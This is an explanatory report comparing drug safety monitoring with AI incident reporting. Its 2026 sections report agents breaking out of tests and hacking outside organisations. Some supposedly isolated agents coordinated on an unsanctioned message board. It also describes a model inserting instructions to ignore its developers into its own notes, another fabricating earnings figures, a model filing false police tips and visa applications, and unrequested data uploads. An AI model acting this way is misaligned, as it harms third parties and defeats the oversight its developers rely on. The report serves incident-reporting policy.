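Corrections can introduce errors. Pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, is known to damage the heart, and VigiBase holds 359 reports of heart failure with it, against 152 expected. If an analyst keeps only reports marked serious, to remove trivial ones, the count becomes 261 against 291 expected, and the signal disappears. For most other drugs, the filter removes reports of minor events and keeps those of heart failure. Heart failure then makes up a larger share of the comparison group, which raises the expected count.

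Broadening a search term can reveal a possible harm or hide one. A search for "respiratory tract infection" with the leukaemia treatment tisagenlecleucel finds 3 reports, with 2 expected. A wider search that includes pneumonia, sinusitis and similar terms finds 109, with 83 expected. For the psoriasis drug efalizumab, the broad category of nerve damage shows nothing unusual, but the specific term "demyelinating polyneuropathy" has 10 reports, with 2 expected. An analyst who tries several definitions will find more harms, but also more flags due to chance.

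The EMA's guideline also suggests watching for sudden increases in reports. A faulty batch, a new pattern of abuse or a new off-label use can cause a harm that was absent before, and a ratio calculated from years of reports is slow to reflect it. Publicity, seasonal vaccination and duplicate reports also produce sudden increases, and according to the guideline, researchers have done little to test this approach.

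### What reviewers do with a flag

Reviewers first check whether the reaction is already on the label or whether the patients' illness explains it. For a vaccine, reviewers following TGA (2025), a document from Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration, ask whether reports have increased recently, whether the individual reports are good enough to support an investigation, and whether outside evidence agrees, such as a positive lower bound for the IC in VigiBase or published cases. Reviewers must at least briefly read the reports before recommending a formal investigation.

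Reading individual reports can also reveal a harm that the statistics miss. VigiBase has 31 reports of sensitivity to sunlight with the asthma drug montelukast, against 37 expected, and no subgroup that Fusaroli and colleagues examined shows an excess. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre nevertheless identified a signal in 2009 from the 16 cases it then had. They came from eight countries, and 15 listed montelukast as the only suspected drug. In four patients the reaction cleared up after they stopped the drug, and in two of those it returned when they took it again. Disproportionality analysis gives a report with this kind of detail the same weight as one with no dates and five other medicines.

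According to Hammad and colleagues, regulators then look for a plausible biological mechanism and for evidence from animal studies, clinical trials, related drugs and population studies. Signals are often dismissed at this step. An excess of reports once linked statins to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, but an FDA investigation and later population studies found no increased risk. A similar excess linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, to acute kidney injury. It disappeared when analysts compared these drugs with other diabetes treatments, and later studies suggest that they may protect the kidneys.

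Many published analyses omit this work. Anyone can download the American data and calculate a ratio, and Fusaroli and colleagues link a recent surge in such papers partly to large language models. Hammad and colleagues cite a review of 100 disproportionality studies, of which 78% did not clearly define their cases, reactions or comparators and 32% did not state what counted as a signal.

Software may take over some of the reading. Lopez and colleagues had four AI agents gather evidence and write out the reasoning for the 1,562 drug-event pairs in their sample, then a junior assessor assigned Naranjo scores. The final classification matched the experts' in 79.4% of pairs. Agreement was weakest on whether something other than the drug could explain the event, which is the most important question to answer about a flag, as the insulin and statin examples show. Scores on this question matched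 in 85.4% of pairs, but the kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance, was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement. The junior assessor also appears to have drafted the expert scores, which may have made the two sets more alike.

If the signal survives, the PRAC can recommend action or ask for more evidence first. For the arthritis drug, it could have the maker analyse every liver case in its next periodic report, submit a report early or carry out a new safety study. In an emergency, it could recommend urgent restrictions on the drug's use.

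## Under-reporting of drug harms and of AI incidents

Disproportionality analysis can use only the reports that people file, and doctors report a small minority of the harms they see. Under-reporting is the share of real harms that never reaches the reporting system. Researchers have measured it many times for medicines. There is no comparable estimate for AI, but the incidents that came to light in 2026 give some idea of how much companies miss.

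### How large the gap is

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a fuller count of harms than the regulator has. They might send every doctor who prescribed a new drug a questionnaire about suspected reactions, then check how many of those reactions had already been reported to the regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared a thorough search for reactions with the ordinary reporting system. For each study, they took the percentage of reactions found by the search that nobody had reported through the ordinary system.

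The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%. Rates were similar in general practice and hospitals. Five studies of general practice suggested that family doctors report serious reactions more readily, with a median of 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones. But five hospital studies found a median of 95% even for serious reactions. Across 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

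If u is the under-reporting rate, the number of real cases is

real cases = reports ÷ (1 − u)

At the median under-reporting rate of 94%, each report represents about 17 cases. At 82% it would be between five and six, and at 98% it would be 50. The 20 reports of jaundice for the arthritis drug in the earlier example could represent anywhere from about 110 to 1,000 patients. A regulator that multiplied its reports by 17 would not know whether the estimate was three times too high or three times too low.

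Another weakness of the studies is that their thorough searches counted suspected reactions, not all of which the drug caused. The review is also 20 years old, and Hazell and Shakir called for research on whether online forms and reports from nurses, pharmacists and patients would help.

Reporting rates vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Doctors reported 4% of 674 episodes over six years. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions. Both studies cover similar, very serious conditions, so local habits probably explain more of the difference than severity does.

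Under-reporting does not always distort the disproportionality statistics. If doctors report 6% of all harms, whatever the drug, every count in the four-way table shrinks by the same factor, and the proportional reporting ratio for the arthritis drug is still 4.0. The ratio is misleading when doctors report one combination of drug and harm more or less readily than the rest, as they did with autism and the measles vaccine.

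Under-reporting mostly delays detection. The European rule for new medicines requires three reports before it flags a combination of drug and reaction. At a reporting rate of 6%, about 50 patients on average have to suffer the reaction before the third report arrives. At 2% it takes about 150 patients, and at 18% about 17.

### Why doctors and patients do not report

*Determinants of under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras, 2009) reviewed studies of the reasons health professionals gave for not reporting. The belief that only severe reactions need reporting appeared in 95% of the studies, lack of time or interest in 77%, and fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion in 72%. These percentages are shares of studies, so they do not show how many professionals held each view.

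*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated the review with studies from 2007 to 2021. The belief that only serious reactions matter still appeared in 86% of studies. Lack of time or interest had risen to 85%, and fear of looking foolish had fallen to 45%. Two new reasons were that reporting was not compulsory and that professionals worried about confidentiality. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed under-reporting by patients, who often did not know that they could report or how.

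Some under-reporting is fairly easy to reduce, at least for a while. Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues (2006) ran a randomised trial in northern Portugal in which trainers visited groups of doctors for about an hour to explain what to report and why. Doctors in the visited areas then reported about ten times as many reactions as doctors elsewhere, including more serious reactions and more unexpected ones. The effect was strongest in the first four months. A tenfold rise from a very low base can still leave many reactions unreported, and the visits need continued funding.

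People harmed by an AI model face worse versions of the same obstacles. A patient with jaundice at least sees a doctor who knows that drugs can damage the liver and that a regulator collects reports, but a person who followed bad advice from a chatbot may never learn that the advice was bad.

### Searching health records

Drug regulators' main response to under-reporting is active surveillance of health records. The largest example is the American Sentinel System, which a 2007 law required the FDA to build. A pilot called Mini-Sentinel came first, and the full system started in 2016.

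In Sentinel, insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format. When the FDA has a question, its contractors write a program that picks out new users of a drug and counts how many develop a given diagnosis. Each organisation runs the program on its own records and returns mostly totals, so individual files stay with the organisation. Unlike spontaneous reports, the results include a count of everyone who took the drug.

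The FDA's Sentinel system has measured a risk too small for a trial to find. Yih, Lieu and colleagues (2014) used Sentinel's pilot to study intussusception, in which part of an infant's bowel folds into itself, after the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq. They estimated about 1.5 extra cases for every 100,000 first doses. The main trial before approval had vaccinated about 34,000 infants, among whom a risk of that size would be expected to cause about half a case. The FDA added the finding to the vaccine's label. Studies abroad had already pointed to the risk, so Sentinel's contribution was to measure it in American infants.

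Sentinel is less reliable where patients on two drugs differ. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of bleeding. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) used records from Sentinel's pilot and found that new users did not seem to bleed more than new users of warfarin, the older drug. The paper suggested that doctors might be reporting harms from a new drug more readily. The paper's comparison adjusted little for differences between the patients. A later FDA study of about 134,000 older patients did adjust for them, and found about two-thirds less bleeding in the skull with dabigatran but 28% more major bleeding in the gut.

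In another case, the records and a trial gave conflicting results. A randomised trial of 16,492 patients found that the diabetes drug saxagliptin raised hospital admissions for heart failure by 27%. Toh, Hampp and colleagues (2016) looked for the same effect in Mini-Sentinel data and found no increase compared with a similar drug. The FDA relied on the trial and added a warning. If regulators had relied on the records alone, they might have told doctors that saxagliptin did not raise the risk.

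Active surveillance also depends on what the records contain. Insurance claims show the diagnoses that doctors bill for and the prescriptions that insurers pay for. They miss patients who never see a doctor and drugs bought without a prescription. Somebody usually has to suspect a harm before the FDA can search for it, so most active surveillance still starts from a case report, a trial result or a guess.

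### What AI companies must report, and how quickly

Rules on AI incidents multiplied in 2025 and 2026. The American ones come mostly from the states (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*, Center for European Policy Analysis). In October 2026, President Trump added a federal demand through the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials he had formed at the end of September.

| Rule | What the company reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
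|---|---|---|---|
| Drug rule | One serious harm that is not on the label | Usually 15 calendar days | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Voluntary way to meet the AI Act, which requires reports "without undue delay" |
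| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | Both take effect at the start of 2027 |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Any incident involving the company's models | Immediately | Announced October 2026, with no stated penalty |
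| OpenAI's own framework | Misalignment, even if its significance is uncertain | 6 business days if ready to publish; 12 after a minor investigation; no fixed limit for larger cases | Voluntary since September 2026 |

Most of the AI deadlines are as short as the drug rule's or shorter. The main difference is which events must be reported. A drug company must report a single patient's liver failure. SB 53 covers the theft or alteration of a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. SB 53 would not cover the death of a user who followed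 a model's wrong advice about painkillers. The EU Code would require a report within ten days if the provider knew about the death and the model's part in it.

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the federal task force's statement, which calls the reporting process "not optional" but does not define an incident or name a penalty. A week later, three federal agencies issued voluntary guidance that is much more exact. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if they affect nobody outside the company. An attack in which a person tricks the model does not count. The guidance also asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs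 that nobody can alter, look for the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

The federal definition is the closest to the drug rule because one event is enough. But companies can ignore it without breaking any law.

### What happened in 2026, and when companies noticed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and copied private code. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns against OpenAI's conduct, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and gone to the police. METR, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

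California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). OpenAI notified the EU, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and began to investigate. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

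Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-out so far has clearly met the American states' definition. The tighter deadlines in New York and Illinois will therefore change little if incidents in 2027 resemble those in 2026.

The threshold is only part of the problem, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The delay between an event and its disclosure is the time the company takes to notice plus the time it then takes to tell anyone. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. In May and August, a model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, none of which the department processed. Anthropic discovered those in late September as well, about four months after the May application, and told the department on 8 October.

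The delays at OpenAI and Google came at the reporting stage. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. It has since apologised. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

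Every deadline in the table that is set in hours or days starts only after the company learns of a problem. A 72-hour rule covering these events would have warned Australia about four weeks sooner, and would have shortened the Philadelphia police's delay of more than two months by perhaps a week. Drug companies' 15-day deadline also starts only when they receive a report, but doctors and patients watch for side effects and can report them directly to the regulator. The Philadelphia police had the tip in their files for two months without knowing that an AI model had written it.

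The test break-ins at Anthropic allow a crude version of Hazell and Shakir's calculation. The company's normal monitoring caught none of the four, which is an under-reporting rate of 100%, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as high as 53%. The January break-in went unnoticed for roughly six months or more. Nobody knows how many break-ins Anthropic's later searches missed.

OpenAI's own disclosures also hint at slow detection. On 16 September it published six cases of models misbehaving. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs. In one, a model added instructions to the summaries it writes for its own later use, including some that told it to ignore its developers' messages. In another, a model made up earnings figures it could not find. *OpenAI discloses six new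 safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest case to the previous October, when a model uploaded data to a public file-hosting service without asking. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company observed in the last six months. If both sources are right, the upload went unnoticed for at least four months.

None of the six cases would have reached a regulator under the state laws. They became public because OpenAI chose to publish them under its new framework, which lets any employee flag a case and appeal to senior leadership if overruled. The company can also delay publishing details for security or legal reasons, and it has no fixed deadline for complex cases that involve other organisations, although those are the cases that people outside the company most need to know about.

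### Near misses, internal use and safe harbour

GovAI argues that existing reporting rules have failed to uncover incidents. The public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, companies that rogue agents had breached, government testers and AI firms' voluntary disclosures. GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent's actions to the company responsible, plan repairs for the authorities to check, and share the lessons with other developers. Governments would also test a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

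*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that could have caused real-world harm as a near miss, and a general-purpose model makes mistakes of that kind every minute. Reporting them all could cause the overload that Bommasani and colleagues warned about. The October guidance has a narrower test, which requires that the event created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. That would include most of OpenAI's six cases and exclude wrong answers in ordinary chats. Following the drug system could reduce the number of reports further, since companies describe patterns of near misses with medicines in the periodic report and do not send each one within 15 days.

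A detailed report on internal use, such as an account of how a model got out of a test environment, could help an attacker or reveal an unannounced product. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce both risks, but then other developers would not learn of a fault that they may share. Reporting also faces a legal obstacle in Europe, where some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption applies to this kind of testing, according to The Next Web.

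The case for a safe harbour is that, without one, a company's lawyers would prefer a vague report. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a regulator. American drug law addresses a small part of this concern. Under section 314.80, the regulation that sets the 15-day deadline, a company's report does not amount to an admission that its drug caused the harm, but injured patients can still sue.

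Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reports that on 12 November the White House task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. A month earlier it had been threatening them. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, instead describes protection for companies that suffer AI-driven cyberattacks and report them in good faith. On that account, the policy would protect Hugging Face but not OpenAI. The meeting was private, and the difference matters because only the first version gives developers a reason to report incidents involving their own models.

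There is a good argument that developers need less protection than they say. Fischer and Presta note that the main American hacking law requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acted alone. Companies have mostly borne no legal responsibility for the break-outs. A safe harbour would therefore waive penalties that hardly exist in exchange for information that a law could require. However, the Federal Trade Commission has threatened action over unsafe AI products, and even an unsuccessful legal threat can make a company cautious. A sensible pilot would bar the use of reports as evidence, leave the underlying conduct open to investigation, and exclude companies that reported late.

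*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53, also concludes that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Industry prefers to keep part of the exchange informal. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which represents the largest developers, distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notification, from information-sharing, in which a company might brief an agency on early findings under terms that both accept. The Forum's members have agreed to share vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities with each other. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found few details of how members use this agreement.

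All of these schemes rely on a provider that can see what its model did. Matias and Zhang (2026) object in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this leaves out open models, which anyone can run without a provider watching. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that a freely available model could drive a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They want incident reporting that is independent of developers. For open models, people affected by an incident would have to do most of the reporting, and they face the same obstacles that keep patients from reporting side effects.

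### Searching the logs

Providers have a better source than health records because they hold the conversations themselves, with the time and the model version. Searching these conversations for harms that no user would report is the AI counterpart of active surveillance, and Anthropic's search for break-ins was an example.

OpenAI published the best-known estimates from ordinary use in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure is about 560,000 people and each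 of the others about 1.2 million.

Spontaneous reporting would not have produced these numbers, because a person having a psychotic episode is unlikely to file a report about a chatbot, and the family may not know that the chatbot played a part.

But the numbers are sensitive to small errors, because the condition is rare. Suppose that 70 in every 100,000 users are in such a state, and that the software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 63 people correctly and 999 by mistake. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.05% of the others, it would raise about 50 false alarms, nearly as many as the true cases. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement could change the figures considerably. Clinicians working with the company also differed over whether the model's replies were acceptable, agreeing with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

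The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused any of the distress, since people already in crisis may turn to a chatbot. They are more useful for judging how the model responds, which does not require knowing what caused the distress. OpenAI reported that in these conversations an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour.

Since then, OpenAI has also searched for harms without specifying them in advance, which Sentinel mostly does not do. OpenAI researchers had AI models read past conversations from users whose settings allowed it, find those in which the user's mood worsened, and consider whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it. These conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the company's rules for model behaviour. That is a modest difference, comparable to a weak disproportionality flag, but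 human reviewers can use it to decide which conversations to read first.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the evidence for the company's risk assessments, so an incident that nobody finds will also be missing from those assessments.

The weak point in searching AI logs for harm is that the provider controls the search. It holds the logs, defines the harm, builds the software that detects it and decides whether to publish. In Sentinel, the FDA decides what to ask, and the insurers that run the search did not make the drug. A regulator could copy Sentinel's arrangement by writing the question itself, having each provider run it on its own logs and collecting only the totals, which would also keep conversations private. It would still need a way to check that a provider had searched all of its logs. Anthropic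 overlooked a set of transcripts in its first search for break-ins, even though it had every reason to be thorough.

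## What AI incident records can and cannot show

American law already requires companies to report harm from one kind of AI product, medical devices that contain AI. Manufacturers must tell the FDA, usually within 30 days, about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, so researchers can check how well this kind of reporting works for AI.

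### Reports on AI medical devices

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports about 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. That is a tiny fraction of the number of reports the FDA receives about drugs.

Two products, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, account for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their own table does not support the 98%, because the four device types with the most reports, out of 20, account for 776 reports, or 82%. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also found that few AI devices have any reports. The 489 adverse events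 it counts all came from 36 devices, about 5% of those it covers.

A long list of reports in MAUDE does not prove that a device is dangerous, because the maker may be more careful about reporting and MAUDE has no figures on how often doctors and patients use each device. A device with few reports may still be dangerous. One system for monitoring hospital patients' heart rhythms had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right staff.

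Many of the reports also lack basic facts.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The paper's raw counts for the second row give 65% instead of 73%, so the gap is smaller but still exists. The missing locations are a particular problem for AI because software that works well in one hospital can do badly in another with different patients.

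Some of the recorded facts are misleading. MAUDE classes two of the 943 events as deaths, both involving the glucose meter. The FDA's rules reserve that category for cases in which the reporter thinks the device may have contributed. But in one case the company reported that the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other the patient's husband said there was no sign that it was involved. A researcher who trusts the category will wrongly count both deaths as possibly related to the device. Another company reported an injury after its heart analysis missed a patient's disease, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

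The larger problem is that the form assumes a device malfunctioned and harmed a patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is a malfunction, because an 80% chance allows for being wrong one time in five. The fault appears only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the diagnoses. Software can also get worse as its patients change, or perform poorly for one ethnic group but well on average. Nobody would file a report on either problem, because neither is a single event. Doctors who find a tool useless will probably ignore it without telling anyone.

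Babic and colleagues suggest that makers also report every three months on changes to their training data, the conditions of use, and the software's performance. These reports would resemble periodic safety reports, and the same reasoning applies to chatbots. If a model flatters millions of people about their medical or financial plans, individual reports would capture the fault badly, because one flattering reply is harmless by itself.

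*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024, of which companies had recalled 43. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found nothing in MAUDE and no safety notice on the websites of 18 European regulators. Some records may exist under other product names, and companies may have found some faults themselves. Even so, a regulator that relied on these public records would have had no warning of about half the recalls. Problems with how people used the device were the most common kind, affecting 12 of the recalled devices. After adjustment, such problems were associated with about three times the risk of recall, but the uncertainty range just included no difference.

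### A device before and after AI

Reports can be more useful when investigators know when a product changed. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, describes a sinus surgery navigation system whose maker added AI in 2021. The FDA received eight reports of malfunction or injury in the system's first three years or so, and at least 100 in the four years or so after the change, roughly nine times as many a year. Some reports allege that the system misled surgeons about where their instruments were inside a patient's head.

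This is a strong reason to investigate, but surgeons may have used the system far more often after 2021, and the number of operations they performed with it is not public. The current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. Reuters also found that only 115 of 1,401 reports on devices on the FDA's AI list mentioned software, algorithms or programming, so the rest may have nothing to do with AI.

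Sorting reports by version is harder when the software changes often. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 45% of FDA-approved AI radiology devices had received software updates. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often cannot tell whether evidence on an earlier version applies to the current one. Most regulators' databases do not mark which devices use AI.

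### Databases built from the news

Most chatbots are not medical devices, so reports about them go elsewhere. The best-known collection is the public AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a published account of harm, even if they doubt that the event qualifies. Editors gather all the sources on one event into a single record, which prevents much double counting. Each record gives the date, a short description, the system involved, its alleged developer, the organisation or person that used it, and the people harmed.

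*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) acknowledges that the exact model in an incident may be unknown. Editors name the model when they know it, but the form has no separate field for its version. The records contain allegations, and the editors do not judge whether they are true. The rules usually exclude wrong chatbot answers that nobody relied on. They also exclude most events in which a system's own safeguard prevented the harm, so the database has little information on how often safeguards work.

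The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically collects news stories about AI from around the world. Nobody with direct knowledge of an event has to report it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says both collections lack activity logs, system details, and records of the tools an AI agent used. Investigators would need this information to find the cause of an incident, and usually to identify the version of the AI model involved.

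Both collections also depend on what journalists choose to cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases over-represent large English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and notes that its data favours sudden, visible events over slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot. Its accounts all came from journalists, parties to lawsuits, regulators or platforms, rather than from children.

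Companies that disclose more can also look worse. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, notes that vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in its counts. If AI companies were ranked by number of records, OpenAI would look worse for having published its six cases of misbehaviour in September 2026. The registry also gives each event one record, whether it had one victim or thousands.

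In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched AI incident databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had eight matching US records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

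The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but three of the 12 summarised a wider problem. One of those three was based on OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. A software count of the people affected rose from two in 2024 to between 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025, almost entirely because of two records.

### Complaints, and a proposal to add them up

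Consumer agencies receive complaints directly from the people affected. In the United States, people can complain about a chatbot company to the Federal Trade Commission. They usually know the company's name and can describe what happened, but they are much less likely to know the model version, because providers can change the model behind a product name without most users noticing.

The agency also has to look for patterns. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) compares two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond to the customer. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from patterns in the complaints, even though outside researchers have found such patterns. Staff of the national vaccine reporting system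 instead mainly look for side effects that people report unusually often with one vaccine. Analysis of those reports later helped to show that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination mostly affected younger men.

Dai and colleagues propose an AI version of the vaccine reporting system, called aggregated individual reporting. It would cover one named system, and anyone affected by that system could file a report. An administrator would add up the reports continuously and act when they showed a fault. The administrator could be the provider, which can withdraw a faulty update at once but can also ignore reports of faults. It could be a customer, such as a hospital that collects its doctors' reports on an AI note-taking tool. It could also be an outside body, which can put public or legal pressure on the provider but knows little beyond what the reports contain and may run out of money.

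The proposal is partly a response to an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Dai and colleagues think the complaints worked because the fault affected almost everyone and led to funny or shocking posts. At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI did not respond in the same way, perhaps partly because it could not fix that problem by restoring an older version. A formal system would give more weight to faults that harm a few people badly and never go viral.

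The proposal has the same weaknesses as spontaneous drug reports. Organised groups could also flood the system with false complaints, as they sometimes do with online reviews.

Users cannot report what an agent does when nobody is watching. In their October 2026 memo on New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang argue that the state should judge risk by how independently a system acts, what tools it has and where people use it, rather than by the computing power used to train it. They want reports from the whole supply chain, including companies that host a model or build products on it. They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, so an agent's own account of an incident is weak evidence. Because no standards exist for AI incident reports, investigators cannot reliably combine reports from different companies.

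### A reporting ratio for a model version

If an agency did collect such reports, it could apply the disproportionality analysis that drug regulators use. Suppose 30 of its 300 reports about version X of a chatbot describe the same harm, such as encouragement to stop taking medication, and 20 of its 1,000 reports about other models describe that harm. A newspaper then runs a series about the harm in rival chatbots, and their users file 200 more reports of it.

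| | Reports of the harm | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version X | 30 | 300 | 10% |
| Other models, before the news | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Other models, after the news | 220 | 1,200 | 18.3% |

Before the news, the proportional reporting ratio is 10% ÷ 2% = 5 (95% range about 2.9 to 8.7), a clear flag for version X. Afterwards it is 10% ÷ 18.3%, or about 0.55 (0.4 to 0.8), so version X looks safer than its rivals although it is just as harmful as before. This is the masking effect that hid venlafaxine behind the statins. If the newspaper had written about version X instead, and the 200 extra reports had named it, the ratio would have risen to 23.

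The agency could recover the original ratio by counting only events that happened before the news, but about a third of the reports on AI medical devices omit the event date.

The analysis also fails if reports do not name the version. Suppose complainants give only the product name, and the agency has 700 reports on earlier versions of the chatbot, 14 of which describe the harm. The product as a whole then has 44 such reports in 1,000. The ratio before the news drops from 5 to 2.2, and investigators cannot tell that the fault began with version X.

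The ratio also depends on which models are used for comparison. If they are mostly coding assistants, a companion chatbot will have a high ratio for self-harm simply because lonely and distressed people use it more. The chatbot's previous version is usually a better comparison, since similar people used it.

### How many cases to expect

A reporting ratio cannot show whether a harm is more common among a product's users than it would have been without the product. To find out, investigators compare the number of cases they observe with the number they would expect anyway:

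expected cases = people exposed × background rate × length of exposure

About 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly the number OpenAI now reports, and they die by suicide at the world rate, the expected number in one week is

1,200,000,000 × (9 ÷ 100,000) × (1 ÷ 52) ≈ 2,080

About 2,000 of its users would therefore die by suicide each week, or some 108,000 a year, even if the chatbot had no effect. Even a new version with 10 million users would have about 70 such deaths in its first four weeks. So a news report that someone died by suicide after using a chatbot is not, by itself, evidence that the chatbot contributed.

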